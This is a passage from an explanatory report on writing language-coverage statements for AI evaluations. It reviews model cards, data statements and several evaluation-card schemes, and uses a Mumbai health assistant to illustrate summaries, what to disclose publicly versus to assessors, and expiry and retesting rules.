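The other proposal is the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) wanted every released model to come with one or two pages on its intended uses, out-of-scope uses, and test results for different groups of people, with confidence intervals where possible. They also asked for results on combinations of groups, citing a failed discrimination lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The company had hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory jobs, so the court saw no discrimination against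 women or Black people. But the women it hired were white and the Black people it hired were men, so Black women got neither job. In the same way, a statement that lists "Hindi" and "Latin letters" separately can hide a failure in romanized Hindi.

### What later schemes add

McMillan-Major and Bender's guide is the third version of data statements. It adds an executive summary, version numbers for both the dataset and its description, and advice to state when something is unknown. It also recommends publishing the description in the dataset's languages. The Mumbai department should follow that advice, because people who write only Hindi or Marathi can't use a summary in English.

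Other schemes describe tests rather than datasets. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) includes a field for the languages a developer evaluated. Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in the card for three models from public documents. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the developer advertised training in 119 languages without clearly identifying the ones it had evaluated. Dhar and colleagues worked out a list of 63 from the benchmarks, and they found no specific safety evaluations. For Gemini Flash 2.0, they couldn't establish any evaluated languages. Both models are old now, but the exercise also shows a limitation of the card, which lists languages for the whole model, so readers can't match a score to a language.

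*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) contains 27 questions about how a test works, including where its inputs came from and who or what judged the answers. It treats language mainly as a possible limitation. For example, its sheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, lists "Limited to English" among the known limitations. A coverage statement needs a separate field for language, because people tend to list only the limitations they have noticed.

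*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses software instead of forms. It collects published results for 5,816 models and links each score to the test, subset and metric that produced it. A language variety could be one of those subsets, so a reader who doubted the claim about Hindi could trace it to the four failures in row 2.

### Making it short enough to read

A coverage statement needs both a summary and a full table, because hardly anyone will read a table with a dozen fields and readers can't check a summary without one. Bender and Friedman proposed the same arrangement for data statements, with a 60-to-100-word summary that points to the long version. Reuel and colleagues present the same evidence in two forms, one for researchers and one for policy readers. For the Mumbai assistant, a third version could be a single message that users see first: "You can write in Hindi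 or Marathi. If you write Marathi in English letters, a nurse will answer."

It isn't clear how well such summaries work. Dhar and colleagues suggest comparing short and long versions to see whether readers can find the test conditions and spot unsupported claims, but they haven't run that study. Until someone does, the safest rule is that a summary may leave out numbers but must keep every condition and exclusion.

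The statement also has to be short enough that people will write it. According to Reuel and colleagues, people have not widely adopted documentation they have to fill in by hand, and the typical benchmark in their collection had only 10.7% of the recommended information. Most of the Mumbai table could come from the test result files, so the department would only have to write the dialect descriptions, conditions and exclusions.

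Strict requirements could reduce language coverage. Bender and Friedman imagine a research association that rejects every paper without a complete data statement. In their scenario, fewer papers come from under-represented regions, and other researchers reuse old datasets because they can copy the existing statements. A regulator that required every field to be filled in could likewise discourage a small team from publishing the only safety test in Bhojpuri. Accepting "unknown" as an answer avoids most of this problem.

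### What to publish and what to give assessors

A list of excluded varieties also shows where the system is weak. This hardly matters for the Mumbai assistant, since nobody gains by making it miss their own emergency. It matters much more for a general model that could help someone make a weapon. If a public table showed that the model often fails to refuse such requests in one language, a person seeking that help would not have to find the weakness themselves.

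The saving may be small, because anyone with a translation tool can try several languages in an afternoon. Secrecy also has a cost for honest users, who can't protect themselves from a gap they don't know about. Still, a developer can give those users most of what they need without publishing everything:

| Information | Public | Outside assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Included varieties, with upper bounds and dates | Yes | Yes |
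| Varieties outside the claim | Yes, as "not covered" | Yes, as "excluded" or "untested" |
| Number of prompts in each variety | Included varieties only | All |
| Failures in excluded varieties, by type of harm | No | Yes |
| The prompts and replies | A harmless sample | All |

Under this arrangement, a Tajik speaker could learn that the claim doesn't cover Tajik, but not whether the developer found failures or never tested it. That loss is acceptable only for serious misuse. For ordinary failures, such as bad medical advice, the developer should publish the reason for each exclusion. It should also block or restrict the excluded varieties where it can, because this makes the gaps safer to publish.

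Keeping the prompts secret is no reason to keep the coverage statement secret too. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend publishing a dataset's documentation whenever possible, even if the dataset is confidential. Similarly, Mitchell and colleagues say that a company that can't disclose its training data should at least describe how the data is distributed over different groups.

### Dates and retesting

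New slang and spellings will gradually make the Mumbai prompts less typical, but the assistant will probably change sooner. In Mitchell and colleagues' model card for the Perspective API's toxicity filter, version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 gave much more even results. A model can also get worse between versions, so results for version 2.3 of the assistant don't carry over to version 2.4.

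Each row therefore needs the date of the test, the date of the text if it is older, and an expiry date. Reuel and colleagues include a field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, but developers fill it in voluntarily. An expiry date takes effect even if everyone forgets about it. If the department sets each row to expire after a year, the included rows become "untested" in October 2027 unless somebody renews them.

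Some events should trigger a new test before then:

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| A new model, new instructions or a new filter | Retest every included row |
| A missed emergency in real use | Retest that row with new prompts |
| An outbreak or a new medicine that brings new words | Add prompts with those words to every included row |
| More than 5% of a month's conversations fall outside the claim | Test the most common of those varieties |
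| A change in ISO 639 or the word list | Check whether the claim has become broader, and test any addition |

The 5% threshold is arbitrary, and a department with few nurses might choose 2%. The count depends on the language detector, so if the detector labels Bhojpuri as Hindi, an influx of Bhojpuri speakers won't push the Bhojpuri count past the threshold. To catch this, someone who knows both languages should regularly read a random sample of the conversations labeled Hindi.
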